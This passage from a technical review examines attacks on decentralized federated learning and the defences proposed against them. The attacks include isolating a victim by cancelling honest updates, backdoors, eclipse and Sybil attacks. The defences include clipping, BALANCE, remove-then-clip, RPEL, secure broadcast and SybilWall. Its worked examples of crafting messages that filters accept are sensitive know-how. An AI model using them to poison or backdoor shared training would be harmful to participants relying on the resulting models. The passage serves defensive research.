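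The theorem's weakness is that it covers only perfect filters. It does not cover a filter that is right 99% of the time, or a rule that limits the harm attackers do without trying to identify them. Self-centred clipping is such a rule, and its convergence guarantees hold when attackers have little enough weight. A participant can benefit from joint training without a perfect filter, as long as the honest updates do more good than the malicious ones do harm.

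The detection game allows a participant to use outside information, such as other participants' updates, but the theorem is stated only in terms of the participant's own data. Suppose nine neighbours send similar updates and a tenth sends something very different. A participant that trusts the majority can discard the tenth update. Because it does so by comparing its neighbours' updates, it may still have a great deal to learn from them. Most robust rules work this way. The method is less reliable with non-IID data and nearly useless to a participant with two neighbours, so the theorem's pessimistic conclusion fits exposed participants better than well-connected ones.

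Raynal and Troncoso think some trade-off between learning and risk might be acceptable in advertising, for example, but not in medicine.

### Small steps

A distance rule that lets honest updates through also lets an attacker send harmful ones of the same size. If the rule lets the attacker move a model by at most 0.1 per round and the attacker's target is 20 away, the attacker needs 200 rounds to reach it. Raynal and Troncoso argue that a stricter limit only makes the attack take longer and that it also slows the honest participants.

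This calculation assumes that nothing moves the model back. If training and honest neighbours together undo a tenth of the displacement every round, the displacement from an attacker that adds 0.1 per round levels off at 1. If they undo only a hundredth, it levels off at 10. Small steps add up without limit only in directions where nothing pushes back, which is roughly the case for a backdoor. The sandtrap only has to cancel what the honest neighbours contribute in each round, so its steps don't need to add up.

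Raynal and Troncoso tested self-centred clipping, Multi-Krum and RoFL on MNIST with 20 participants, two of them malicious. The attackers used state-override, which lets an attacker choose the result of the receiver's average. They tried to set all the model's parameters to zero. With self-centred clipping, all participants were linked to one another, while the other two rules ran on a server. Training lasted 50 rounds.

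With non-IID data, accuracy did not improve under any of the three rules, and the models drifted towards the attackers' target, almost reaching it under Multi-Krum. With IID data, the participants learned, but their models still drifted towards the target, though more slowly. Raynal and Troncoso expect that the attack would eventually have succeeded, but a drift seen over 50 rounds could also level off, as in the calculation above.

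The result for Multi-Krum is odd because the attackers should have to send messages far from all the honest updates to cancel everyone else's contribution, and Multi-Krum is designed to discard such messages. The paper doesn't explain why the rule accepted them.

For self-centred clipping, they also varied the clipping radius.

| Radius | Learning with no attack | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|
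| 0.5 | None within 50 rounds | Models move very slowly towards the target |
| 1 | Some | Attackers gain partial influence |
| 5 | Fast | Attackers overwrite the models almost completely |

So the choice of radius involves a tradeoff between learning and safety, at least over these 50 rounds. But learning was measured in runs without attackers and harm in runs with them, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the participants' models were at each radius under attack. Only three widely spaced radii were tested, so we also can't tell whether a radius between 1 and 5 would have been a tolerable compromise.

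### Failures that the error rate hides

Two further tests used tasks that other researchers had proposed for joint training. In one, ten participants, two of them malicious, each used between 39 and 80 medical records to predict diabetes. Under all three rules, the honest participants' models answered "no diabetes" for every patient, so they missed everyone who was ill. Their error rate still settled at 32% because most patients in the test data were healthy. That matched the best result in the original diabetes study, so the defence seemed to have worked when judged by error rate alone.

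An all-zero model gives the same answer for every input, so a successful attack should look like this. A victim that checked only its overall error rate would have had no reason to suspect anything, but counting errors separately for ill and healthy patients would have exposed the problem.

In the other test, 11 vehicles, one of them malicious, learned to predict a steering angle from a photograph of the road. The typical error was about 0.25, compared with 0.107 in the original study. Raynal and Troncoso trained for 300 rounds instead of 3,000, which may account for part of the difference. With Multi-Krum and RoFL, the model always predicted driving straight ahead. With self-centred clipping, every honest vehicle's model predicted turns that were far too small and always in the same direction.

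### A radius that the attacker can enlarge

Since no participant can calculate the ideal radius of He and colleagues, Raynal and Troncoso looked at a version that includes everyone's updates:

τ_i = √( (1/n) · Σ_j ‖x_i − x_j‖² )

Here n is the number of updates, including the participant's own. The sum is a problem because it includes the attacker's message. In the earlier example, the victim is at 2, its honest neighbours are at 4 and 6, there is one attacker, and each update has a weight of 1/4.

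| Attacker sends | Radius | Victim ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.24 | 3.06 |
| −4 | 3.74 | 2.5 |
| −98 | 50.05 | −9.0 |

The victim accepts more of a message the further away it is. With four updates, a very distant message increases the clipping radius to about half the message's distance, so clipping removes only half of the message. The attacker can double the message to make up for that, so the rule no longer limits the attacker's influence.

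The ideal radius leaves the attacker's message out of the sum, so the attacker can't enlarge it directly, but can still do so indirectly. The radius grows in proportion to the distances between honest models, which the attacker can increase in earlier rounds by pushing honest participants apart. When Raynal and Troncoso ran a dissensus attack on participants using the computed radius, the average radius almost tripled. They conclude that an attacker could triple the speed of a later attack this way. The larger radius also clips honest updates less, which should offset some of the damage.

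Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2024), in *Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, saw a similar weakness in a linear regression task. Of the attacks they tried on self-centred clipping with an adaptive radius, the crudest, which sends very large values, did the most damage. They attribute this to the adaptive radius.

Yang and Ghaderi (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*, proposed a remedy. Each participant first discards the neighbours' models furthest from its own, up to a total weight of δ_max, the largest Byzantine weight it expects anyone to have. It then computes a radius from the models that remain,

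τ_i = √( (1/δ_max) · Σ_j W_ij · ‖x_i − x_j‖² )

and clips those models to it. The participant gives the weight of the discarded models to its own. In the example, with δ_max = 1/4, the victim discards one update. If the attacker sends −98 or −4, that update is the attacker's, and the victim moves to 3.5.

The attacker can do better by sending 0. The victim then discards the honest 6 because it is the furthest update. The remaining updates, 4 and 0, pull equally in opposite directions, so the victim stays at 2, completely isolated by an unremarkable message. With self-centred clipping and the ideal radius, the victim would still move to 2.38 after the attacker sent −4. The published guarantee for remove-then-clip allows this isolation, because in this example the result of one exchange can differ from the honest average by up to 6.3, and the attack needs a difference of only 1.5.

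Having a larger number of honest neighbours helps the victim. If it had five honest neighbours at 4, all with equal weight, an attacker sending a value just above 0 would make the victim discard one of them and would cancel the pull of another. The victim would still receive about 60% of the honest pull.

Yang and Ghaderi compared the rules on a random graph of 30 participants, with non-IID images of handwritten digits. Against dissensus, a neural network trained with remove-then-clip was more accurate than one trained with self-centred clipping, by 13 points with five Byzantine participants and by 35 points with ten. The advantage was only 4 or 5 points against an attack that hides small shifts within the normal spread of honest updates. All the attacks tested were older than remove-then-clip, and none was designed to make a participant discard honest neighbours.

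The rule also needs an estimate of δ_max. Yang and Ghaderi suggest starting with a low value and raising it until training reaches a satisfactory accuracy. A participant whose data cover only part of the task can't easily tell when training has reached that point.

### Testing updates on local data

Raynal and Troncoso examined two behaviour-based rules, which test how models perform instead of measuring distances. Under RD-SVM, a participant rejects a neighbour's model if it does worse than the participant's own on a set of test examples. Under error-rate-based rejection, the participant measures the error rate of the combined updates with and without each one, and discards the updates that raise it most.

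A participant can test an update only on its own data. Suppose that data contains only zeros and ones. An attacker can pass the test by sending a model that recognises both perfectly and gets every other digit wrong. An honest neighbour whose data contains only eights and nines may send a model that does badly on zeros and ones, and fail. The participant needs help with the other eight digits but has no data for testing how well a model recognises them.

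Raynal and Troncoso turn this into a second theorem, in which an update counts as malicious if it actually behaves badly across the whole range of inputs. A participant's advantage in the detection game is then proportional to its advantage in the learning game. Their proof sketch shows that both advantages depend on how well the participant's data represent the task, but it doesn't derive an exact proportion. Gaps in the data give a participant plenty to learn from others but make its judgement unreliable in the same places, so a participant that can judge updates well has little to learn from them.

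This argument is convincing for a participant whose data lack whole categories, but less so for one that has few examples. Checking a model takes much less data than training one. With 100 randomly chosen test images, a participant can estimate a received model's accuracy to within 14 percentage points, with 95% confidence. That is enough to tell a good model from a ruined one, though too few images to train a model well. So a participant with a small but representative dataset can have a high learning potential and still reject the worst attacks. It couldn't detect a backdoor this way, because its test images don't contain the trigger.

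The experiments partly support both halves of this claim. Raynal and Troncoso gave one of ten participants increasing amounts of MNIST data and recorded how often it judged the others' updates correctly. When they added one digit at a time, its judgement improved sharply only once it had data for eight of the ten digits. With only two digits, half of the updates it accepted were harmful. When they added random samples of all digits instead, its judgement improved much more smoothly.

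Even with a random tenth of the data, the participant accepted 31.5% of harmful updates under RD-SVM and 36.9% under error-rate-based rejection. These updates came from honest participants, not attackers, and counted as harmful because they fell on the wrong side of the threshold. Many probably only just crossed it and would have done little damage. Raynal and Troncoso argue that a real attacker would evade the test more often. An attacker could do so by staying close to the threshold, but each update would then do less harm.

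Raynal and Troncoso repeated the experiment with a server judging the updates and found that it had the same difficulty when its test data covered only part of the task.

### BALANCE and the attackers who moved

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, proposed a distance rule called BALANCE, which becomes stricter as training goes on. Participant i accepts the model x_j only if

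‖x_i − x_j‖ ≤ g · e^(−κ·t/T) · ‖x_i‖

where t is the current round and T the total number of rounds. The limit is therefore a fraction of the length of the participant's own model. It starts at g and shrinks at a rate set by κ, on the reasoning that honest models should grow more alike. The participant averages the models it has accepted, then combines that average with its own model, to which it gives a weight of α.

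Fang and colleagues used g = 0.3, κ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the limit fell from 30% of the model's length at the start to 11% at the end. They tested several types of attack, including a backdoor, on networks such as regular graphs, random graphs and a ring. They reported that BALANCE defended effectively and outperformed earlier methods, and they proved that it converges under attack. The attackers kept the same positions in every test on a given graph.

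Gabrielli and Tolomei reused the random graph and the ring from that study, each with 20 participants, and changed only which four were malicious. They chose the four with their swap search, which looks for the set of attackers with the most influence on the network. The table shows how often the backdoor worked, averaged over honest participants.

| Network | Original positions | Positions from the swap search |
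|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 39.2% | 99.8% |
| Ring | 16.0% | 82.4% |

On the random graph, the backdoor's average success rate of 99.8% over 16 honest participants means that it worked at least 96.8% of the time on every one of them, so the filter gave none of them useful protection. An attack on accuracy, run for 300 rounds, did limited damage from the original positions and increasing damage from the new ones.

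The attackers' positions on a ring affect how many honest participants they neighbour. Four attackers side by side have only two honest neighbours, while four spread around the ring can have eight. Spreading them out also splits the honest participants into separate groups, a situation that many proofs of robustness exclude.

The retest is strong evidence that a defence can look good because its attackers were badly placed. But Gabrielli and Tolomei used far looser settings, so it is much weaker evidence about BALANCE as Fang and colleagues designed it.

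| | Original study | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Limit at the start, as a share of the model's length | 30% | 150% |
| Limit at the end | 11% | 91% |
| Weight on accepted neighbours | 50% | 75% |
| Backdoored models | Scaled up | Not scaled up |

With a limit of 150%, a participant would accept even an all-zero model, which is exactly one model-length away, for the first 81% of training. Under the original settings, it would never accept one. The looser settings applied to both sets of positions, so the comparison between positions is fair, but it doesn't show how the stricter rule would have performed.

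The difference between the backdoor attacks has the opposite effect. In the original study, the attackers scaled up their models to outweigh the honest ones, which also made the attackers' models easier to reject. In the retest, the attackers trained normally on data that included mislabelled images with the trigger, so their models probably looked much like the honest ones. A stricter limit may not stop such models.

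Gabrielli and Tolomei also found that the backdoor could be more successful under BALANCE than under plain averaging. They suggest that the filter changes how much influence each neighbour has. On a ring, for example, the Metropolis–Hastings rule gives each neighbour a weight of 1/3. Under BALANCE with the retest's settings, two accepted neighbours get 0.375 each. If the participant rejects its honest neighbour because of unusual data, the attacker gets the full 0.75.

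None of these tests used the sandtrap, but a small calculation suggests that BALANCE would not stop it either. Suppose the victim is at 20, with honest neighbours at 22 and 24. Under the original settings, the victim accepts models within 6 of its own at the start of training. The attacker sends 14, which is just acceptable. The three neighbours' models average 20, so the victim doesn't move. At the end of training the limit is 2.2, so the victim rejects the honest 24 without the attacker's help. The attacker then only needs to send 18 to cancel the 22.

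Having more neighbours helps the victim, as it does with remove-then-clip. If the victim had four honest neighbours at 24, the attacker would have to send 4 to cancel them, and the victim would reject that value at any point in training. At the start, the attacker could at most halve the victim's progress in that round, by sending 14. Towards the end, though, the victim would reject all four honest neighbours and become isolated even if the attacker did nothing.

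### Finding a rule's weak spot

An attacker who knows the victim's rule can search for the most damaging message that the rule will accept. Schroth and colleagues turned this into a general method, using a tool from statistics called the sensitivity curve. It shows how much one added value changes the result of a rule:

N · (result with the added value − result without it)

where N is the number of values including the new one. Suppose a participant has the honest values 2, 3, 4 and 6. Under the mean, the curve rises without limit as the added value grows. The median of the four values is 3.5, and any added value of 4 or more moves it to 4, so the curve is flat at 2.5 from there on. For a rule that rejects distant values, the curve rises and then drops to zero at the point of rejection. BALANCE is of this type, and the 14 in the example above sits right at the edge.

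The attacker sends the value at which the curve is highest. It also pushes in a consistent direction from round to round, because pushes in random directions largely cancel. A hundred pushes of length 1 move a model by 100 if they all point the same way, but only by about 10 if their directions are random. Each message is specific to its receiver, so an attacker could presumably use the method on one victim and send everyone else honest updates.

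In the paper's simulations, 30 participants formed a densely linked random graph, and every honest participant had an honest majority in its neighbourhood. On MNIST, with a fifth of all participants malicious, the attack reduced accuracy under Huber aggregation, which gives full weight to nearby updates and progressively less to distant ones, to the level of random guessing. Of the attacks tested, it was also the most damaging against a rule that repeatedly discards the update furthest from the average, even though the participants knew exactly how many updates to discard.

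The method worked less well against self-centred clipping, or at least the mathematics was harder. The message that does the most damage in one round points in a direction that changes from round to round, so the attacker can't push as hard as possible every round and also keep pushing in the same direction. Schroth and colleagues leave the best attack on this rule as an open question. However, they judge attacks by distance from the honest result, which a sandtrap attacker doesn't need to maximise. It wants the victim to end up at the attacker's own model.

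Most of these rules also assume that a participant has more honest neighbours than dishonest ones. An attacker targeting a single participant has good reason to break that assumption by concentrating its links on that victim. *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses participants with more than half of their neighbours malicious. Its method, DFL-Dual, sorts neighbours into clusters and builds up trust in some of them to exclude the rest from the average. Sun et al. report that it outperforms existing rules for networks with and without a server.

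Clustering alone can't identify the honest cluster when the dishonest one is larger. The participant must also use something of its own, such as its model or data, and how much that helps again depends on how much it already knows. Raynal and Troncoso didn't test rules that combine distance with behaviour, but they expected such rules to face the same conflict.

### Who the reported figures describe

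The studies differ in whose results they report.

| Study | Rules under test | Whose results |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | BALANCE and earlier rules | The worst-off honest participant |
| Gabrielli and Tolomei | BALANCE | The average honest participant, with maps of individual results |
| Raynal and Troncoso | Self-centred clipping, Multi-Krum, RoFL | Honest participants as a group, and individual models in the driving task |
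| Schroth and colleagues | Huber aggregation and others | Not stated |
| Yang and Ghaderi | Remove-then-clip and earlier rules | Not stated |

Fang and colleagues chose the worst-off participant because averages can mislead, as the retest on the ring illustrates. An average backdoor success of 16.0% over 16 honest participants could mean that the backdoor worked about one time in six on everybody. It could equally mean that it always worked on two participants, worked about half the time on a third, and never worked on the other 13. The second is probably closer to the truth, since a backdoor fades with distance along a ring.

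When attackers try to harm everyone, the worst-off participant's result still doesn't measure how well a rule protects a chosen victim. An attacker that picked its victim in advance could choose its links, its position and every message to harm that participant, and could leave the rest of the network alone to avoid attention. The sandtrap experiment of 2023 tested an attack on a single participant, but only against self-centred clipping.

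## Which changes to the network or the protocol protect the most exposed participant?

Robust rules offer little protection to a participant with few neighbours. Designers can instead change who exchanges updates with whom, or change the protocol so that an attacker can't send each neighbour something different. Most of these changes require extra messages, and several work only if every participant can reach all the others.

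### Adding links

He et al. recommend adding random links. In their dumbbell network, where two groups of ten held different digits, one extra link between the groups raised the spectral gap γ from 0.0154 to 0.0286. Their bound on the training error is proportional to 1/γ², so the extra link cuts the bound to 29% of its previous value. The network already had 91 links, so adding one increases the total by about 1%.

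The extra link improves security much less than this figure suggests. The bound holds only if the largest Byzantine weight is small compared with γ², which is still only 0.0008 with the link. An attacker next to a bridge participant would have a weight of about 1/12, roughly a hundred times γ². He and colleagues' example of a network where clipping provably works has γ = 0.35 and about 10% attackers. They tested the extra link only without attackers. With it, plain averaging and self-centred clipping learned faster, but the three other robust rules stayed at 50% accuracy.

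A second bridge between groups should help more directly against isolation. If an attacker cancels the updates crossing one bridge, the groups can still exchange information over the other. But each new link also raises the chance that a participant has a dishonest neighbour.

*FedSharp* uses much denser links. In its ring of 100 participants, 33 of them dishonest, each participant stores the latest models of the 66 before it, so at least 33 of those models come from honest participants wherever the attackers are placed. The participant discards models in which a single parameter stands out, tests the rest on its own data and averages the 33 with the lowest loss. The researchers tested this against attackers that send the average honest model with one parameter changed by a large amount. On MNIST, the worst-off honest participant did almost as well as the average honest participant. It reached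 94.7% accuracy with IID data, where the average was 94.9%, and 93.3% with non-IID data, where the average was 93.8%.

The test on local data might give attackers a way to harm one chosen victim, though none of these attackers tried to. They could send the victim models very close to its own latest one, which would do well on its data. With random placement, about 22 of the 66 stored models come from attackers, so such models could take many of the 33 places in the average, and the victim could end up learning mostly from itself.

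### Drawing new neighbours every round

*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* describes RPEL (Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning), in which participants have no fixed neighbours. In each round, every honest participant picks a few others at random, asks for their models and combines them with its own using a robust rule. Participants accept only the models they ask for, so an attacker reaches only those who happen to pick it.

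Robust rules need an honest majority, so a participant is in danger when attackers supply at least half of the updates it combines, including its own. Suppose a tenth of a very large network is dishonest and a participant draws three neighbours. It then combines four updates, so two attackers are enough to endanger it. The chance of drawing exactly two is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, and the chance of drawing three is 0.1%, so the chance of danger in any one round is 2.8%. The table extends this calculation to larger draws and to 200 rounds of training in a network of 100,000.

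| Neighbours drawn | Danger in one round | Danger at least once in 200 rounds | Expected cases among all 90,000 honest participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 99.7% | 504,000 |
| 15 | 0.0034% | 0.7% | 600 |
| 30 | 0.0000004% | 0.00007% | 0.07 |

With three fixed neighbours, 2.8% of participants would be in danger in every round and the others never. Drawing three neighbours at random each round would instead put every participant in danger in about six rounds out of 200. Random draws help the participants who would have been permanently exposed, but harm everyone else unless each draw is large enough to make the danger negligible. Thirty neighbours are enough here, which agrees with the paper's simulations.

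The number of neighbours needed grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. For 95% certainty, the paper's simplest sufficient condition requires 497 neighbours in a network of 1,000 participants and 635 in a network of 100,000, far more than were needed in the simulations.

Changing neighbours should also disrupt a sandtrap, because the attacker has to cancel the honest updates round after round. A participant that draws only three neighbours meets no attacker in 73% of rounds.

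In the experiments, the attackers saw the honest updates each participant had received and wrote a separate message for it. With 20 participants, three of them dishonest, and six neighbours per draw, accuracy on CIFAR-10 came close to 75%. That was about as good as exchanging models with all 19 others, and took 120 model transfers per round instead of 380. RPEL's worst-off participant also did consistently better than the worst-off participant under older robust rules on fixed random networks with the same number of exchanges, especially when links were few. This comparison somewhat disadvantaged the older rules, because the random networks did not always meet the connectivity conditions those rules require.

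RPEL's convergence guarantee applies to each honest participant separately, including the most exposed one. But the sufficient condition for it requires more than six honest updates in every draw, counting the participant's own. The CIFAR-10 experiment guaranteed only four, so the theory does not cover its good result. Its attackers also tried to harm everyone rather than one chosen victim.

The method assumes that any participant can contact any other equally easily, which rules out sensors with short-range radios. Attackers can also delay their replies and hold up anyone who waits for them, but the analysis assumes that everyone answers on time.

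### When attackers influence the draw

In a large network, no participant has a complete list of members. Each uses a peer-sampling protocol, which gives it a short list of names that changes as participants pass names to one another. Attackers can flood the protocol with their own names. In an eclipse attack, they fill a victim's whole list, cutting the victim off from honest participants without having to cancel anyone's updates.

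In *Hopper*, Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Reveillere (2026) emulated 1,000 participants, a fifth of them dishonest, each with a list of 20 names. They first used an existing protocol, AUPE, which counts how often each name turns up and makes frequent names less likely to enter the list. The attackers behaved normally for 10,000 rounds, then promoted only one another. Their share of honest participants' lists rose from 20% to about 68%. For a participant who draws 15 neighbours from such a list, this raises the chance that attackers supply at least half of the updates from 0.4% to 93%.

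AUPE reacts slowly because old counts outweigh new ones. Suppose every name has appeared 1,000 times, and attackers' names then start to appear ten times as often as honest names. Once each honest name has appeared another 10 times and each attacker's name another 100, the totals are 1,010 and 1,100, so AUPE treats the attackers' names as only 9% more common. Mukam and colleagues propose a replacement, Hopper, which lets old counts decay and recovers faster.

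*GRANITE* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) presents a sampling protocol designed for learning. Belal and colleagues argue that earlier protocols limit the attackers' share only on average over many rounds, but one bad round can be enough to let poisoned models spread from neighbour to neighbour. In GRANITE, each participant keeps a growing record of every name it has met, which makes repeating a name less useful. It also estimates how many attackers its current list is likely to contain and adjusts its robust rule to match. They report that learning still worked with up to 30% attackers, in networks up to nine times sparser than the theory of robust rules requires.

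### Making everyone use the same updates

Secure broadcast prevents an attacker from getting different updates accepted by different participants. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) builds it into a system called DFL-C. Each participant sends its update to all the others, and every recipient forwards what it received to everyone else. Participants can accept an update only if at least N − F of them have forwarded identical copies, where N is the number of participants and F is the maximum number that may be dishonest.

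Suppose A, B and C are honest and M is not, so accepting an update requires three matching copies. M sends −4 to A and 5 to B and C. The 5 gets two copies from B and C, and a third if M also supports it. The −4 can get at most two, from A and M. So either A ends up with 5 like everyone else, or nobody uses M's update.

The participants then vote on which updates to include, and all of them combine the chosen updates with the same formula, so they finish the round with identical models. If fewer than a third of the participants are dishonest, honest ones supply more than half of the chosen updates.

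The common set of updates protects a victim more than the ban on inconsistent updates does. In a sparse network, M could comply with the ban by sending −4 to all its neighbours and still isolate A, though this would also disturb M's other neighbours. In DFL-C, all participants combine the same updates, so none is more exposed than another.

Li and colleagues compared DFL-C with the distance rule BALANCE in a network of ten participants, some of which trained on wrong labels. The data were strongly non-IID. The table shows percentage accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and on CIFAR-10.

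| | DFL-C, everyone | BALANCE, average | BALANCE, worst-off | BALANCE, best-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 69.4 | 63 | 47 | 74 |
| Fashion-MNIST, attack | 68.3 | 55 | 35 | 69 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 48.1 | 43 | 29 | 51 |
| CIFAR-10, attack | 45.7 | 36 | 19 | 48 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the worst-off participant would gain 33 points under attack by switching from BALANCE to DFL-C, but it would gain 22 points even without attackers. Each participant learned from only five neighbours under BALANCE, whereas under DFL-C it could learn from the whole network. Most of the benefit therefore comes from wider sharing rather than from resistance to the attack. The best-off participants would lose a little by switching.

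A poisoned update can still do harm under secure broadcast. Li and colleagues also ran a version that takes a plain average of the agreed updates. It withstood inconsistent updates but did clearly worse than DFL-C when attackers trained on wrong labels. DFL-C uses trust scores to reduce the weight of updates that lie far from the others or change abruptly between rounds. This may also reduce the influence of an honest participant with unusual data.

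The protocol requires a lot of communication. The number of messages each participant sends per round grows with the square of the network's size, and every pair of participants must be able to communicate. Li and colleagues tested it with 4 to 13 participants. Reaching agreement took tens of milliseconds for a small image classifier and from a few seconds to tens of seconds for larger ones. This delay hardly matters on Raspberry Pi computers, which took one to four hours to train for a round. On machines with graphics processors, a round of training took 3 to 10 seconds, so agreeing on a large model could take longer than training it.

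### Comparing signed messages

Participants in a sparse network could use a defence that needs fewer resources. If everyone signs their updates, neighbours can compare short fingerprints of what they received. If M signs −4 for A and 5 for B in the same round, the two signatures prove that M cheated. A and B need a communication channel that M does not control, and both must know M's public signature key.

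He et al. object that signature schemes for whole networks need communication that grows with the square of the number of participants. These schemes also require everyone to have a unique identity that all the others know, which He et al. consider unrealistic in a general network. Comparing fingerprints among a few neighbours would need less communication but catch fewer attackers. An attacker whose only link is to the victim sends a single message, so there is nothing to compare it with. An attacker with two identities can use one for the victim and the other for everyone else, and each identity will look consistent.

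### Limiting fake identities

In a Sybil attack, one attacker joins under many names, which undermines any defence that relies on attackers being a minority. If ten attackers in a network of 100 create ten identities each, they control 100 of the 190 identities. Networks can make identities harder to obtain, for example by requiring newcomers to solve a computational puzzle or receive an invitation, but this also discourages honest people from joining.

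Werthenbach and Pouwelse's SybilWall (*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, 2023) tries to recognise fake identities, or Sybils, by their similarity. It assumes that one attacker's Sybils share poisoned training data and therefore send similar models. SybilWall builds on FoolsGold, an earlier rule for servers that scores each participant as 1 minus its greatest similarity to any other. If two Sybils have a similarity of 0.99 and an honest participant is never more than 0.6 similar to anyone, the Sybils score 0.01 and the honest participant scores 0.4. After further adjustments, these scores become weights in the average.

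A participant with only one Sybil neighbour would have no similar model to compare that neighbour's model with. SybilWall therefore has participants pass on signed records of other people's models. Each message contains the sender's own record, which is the running sum of all its models, and one other record picked at random, with records from nearby participants more likely to be picked. With the paper's settings, each extra link a record has travelled cuts its chance of being picked by 55%. The recipient can work out the sender's latest model by subtracting the previous record from the new one, so the model doesn't need to be sent separately and a message is about twice the usual size rather than three times.

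Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested SybilWall with 99 honest participants, each with at most eight neighbours. With four Sybil links per honest participant, SybilWall and FoolsGold were largely unaffected, while most other rules failed. With one link per honest participant, SybilWall stopped attackers from swapping two labels, but a backdoor slowly became more successful throughout training. Adding more Sybils made both attacks less successful, so an attacker has little reason to create many identities. These results are averages over honest participants, so they don't show how the most exposed one fared.

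The method offers little protection against a sandtrap. Werthenbach and Pouwelse state that it does not stop a single attacker, and they exclude eclipse attacks by assuming that every participant has at least one honest neighbour. They also assume that each participant sends the same model to all its neighbours. Even when two Sybils cooperate, their messages need not be similar. If a victim holds 2, its honest neighbours hold 4 and 6, and all weights are equal, two Sybils can isolate it with any pair of messages that add up to −2, such as −9 and 7.

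Participants could also use the signed records to detect inconsistent updates, since two different records signed by the same participant for the same round prove that the signer cheated. SybilWall does not check for this cheating because it assumes that it does not occur.

### Could a victim notice that it is isolated?

A victim could detect a perfect sandtrap because averaging leaves its model exactly as it was, even though the updates it receives differ from its own. In a model with thousands of parameters, this would almost never happen by chance, and checking for it would take almost no computation. But an attacker could avoid the check by leaving a small part of the honest updates' effect in place, or by adding a shift that doesn't help the victim learn.

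A better check would be for the participant to train a second model alone and see whether the shared model is more accurate. This would roughly double the participant's computing work. The comparison could have exposed SelfishAttack under plain averaging, where victims did barely better than participants that trained alone.

Like tests of neighbours' updates, this works only if the victim's test data cover the whole task. A sandtrap victim like those of 2023 that had a small set of images of all ten digits would find that its two models did equally badly, while some of the models it received from neighbours did much better.

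Noticing the attack does not reveal who is behind it. A victim at 2 that receives 4, 6 and −4 can see that the three updates average to 2 and so would leave it where it is, but the −4 might come from an honest participant with unusual data. Its safest response may be to look for new neighbours. The published sandtrap and SelfishAttack experiments did not let victims check for updates that cancel out, so they don't show how often this check would raise false alarms.

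### Larger models

DFL-C, RPEL, SybilWall and FedSharp were all tested on image classifiers, most of them small. Several of these defences would need much more bandwidth or storage if participants were training language models. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A participant that draws 15 neighbours, as in some of RPEL's experiments, would have to download 210 gigabytes in every round. Storing 66 models, as FedSharp does, would take 924 gigabytes.

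Agreement would also become slower. The largest classifier in the DFL-C tests has about 25 million parameters. If agreeing on it takes ten seconds and the time grows in proportion to model size, agreeing on the language model would take about 45 minutes per round. Comparing signed fingerprints would scale much better, because a fingerprint's length doesn't depend on the size of the model.
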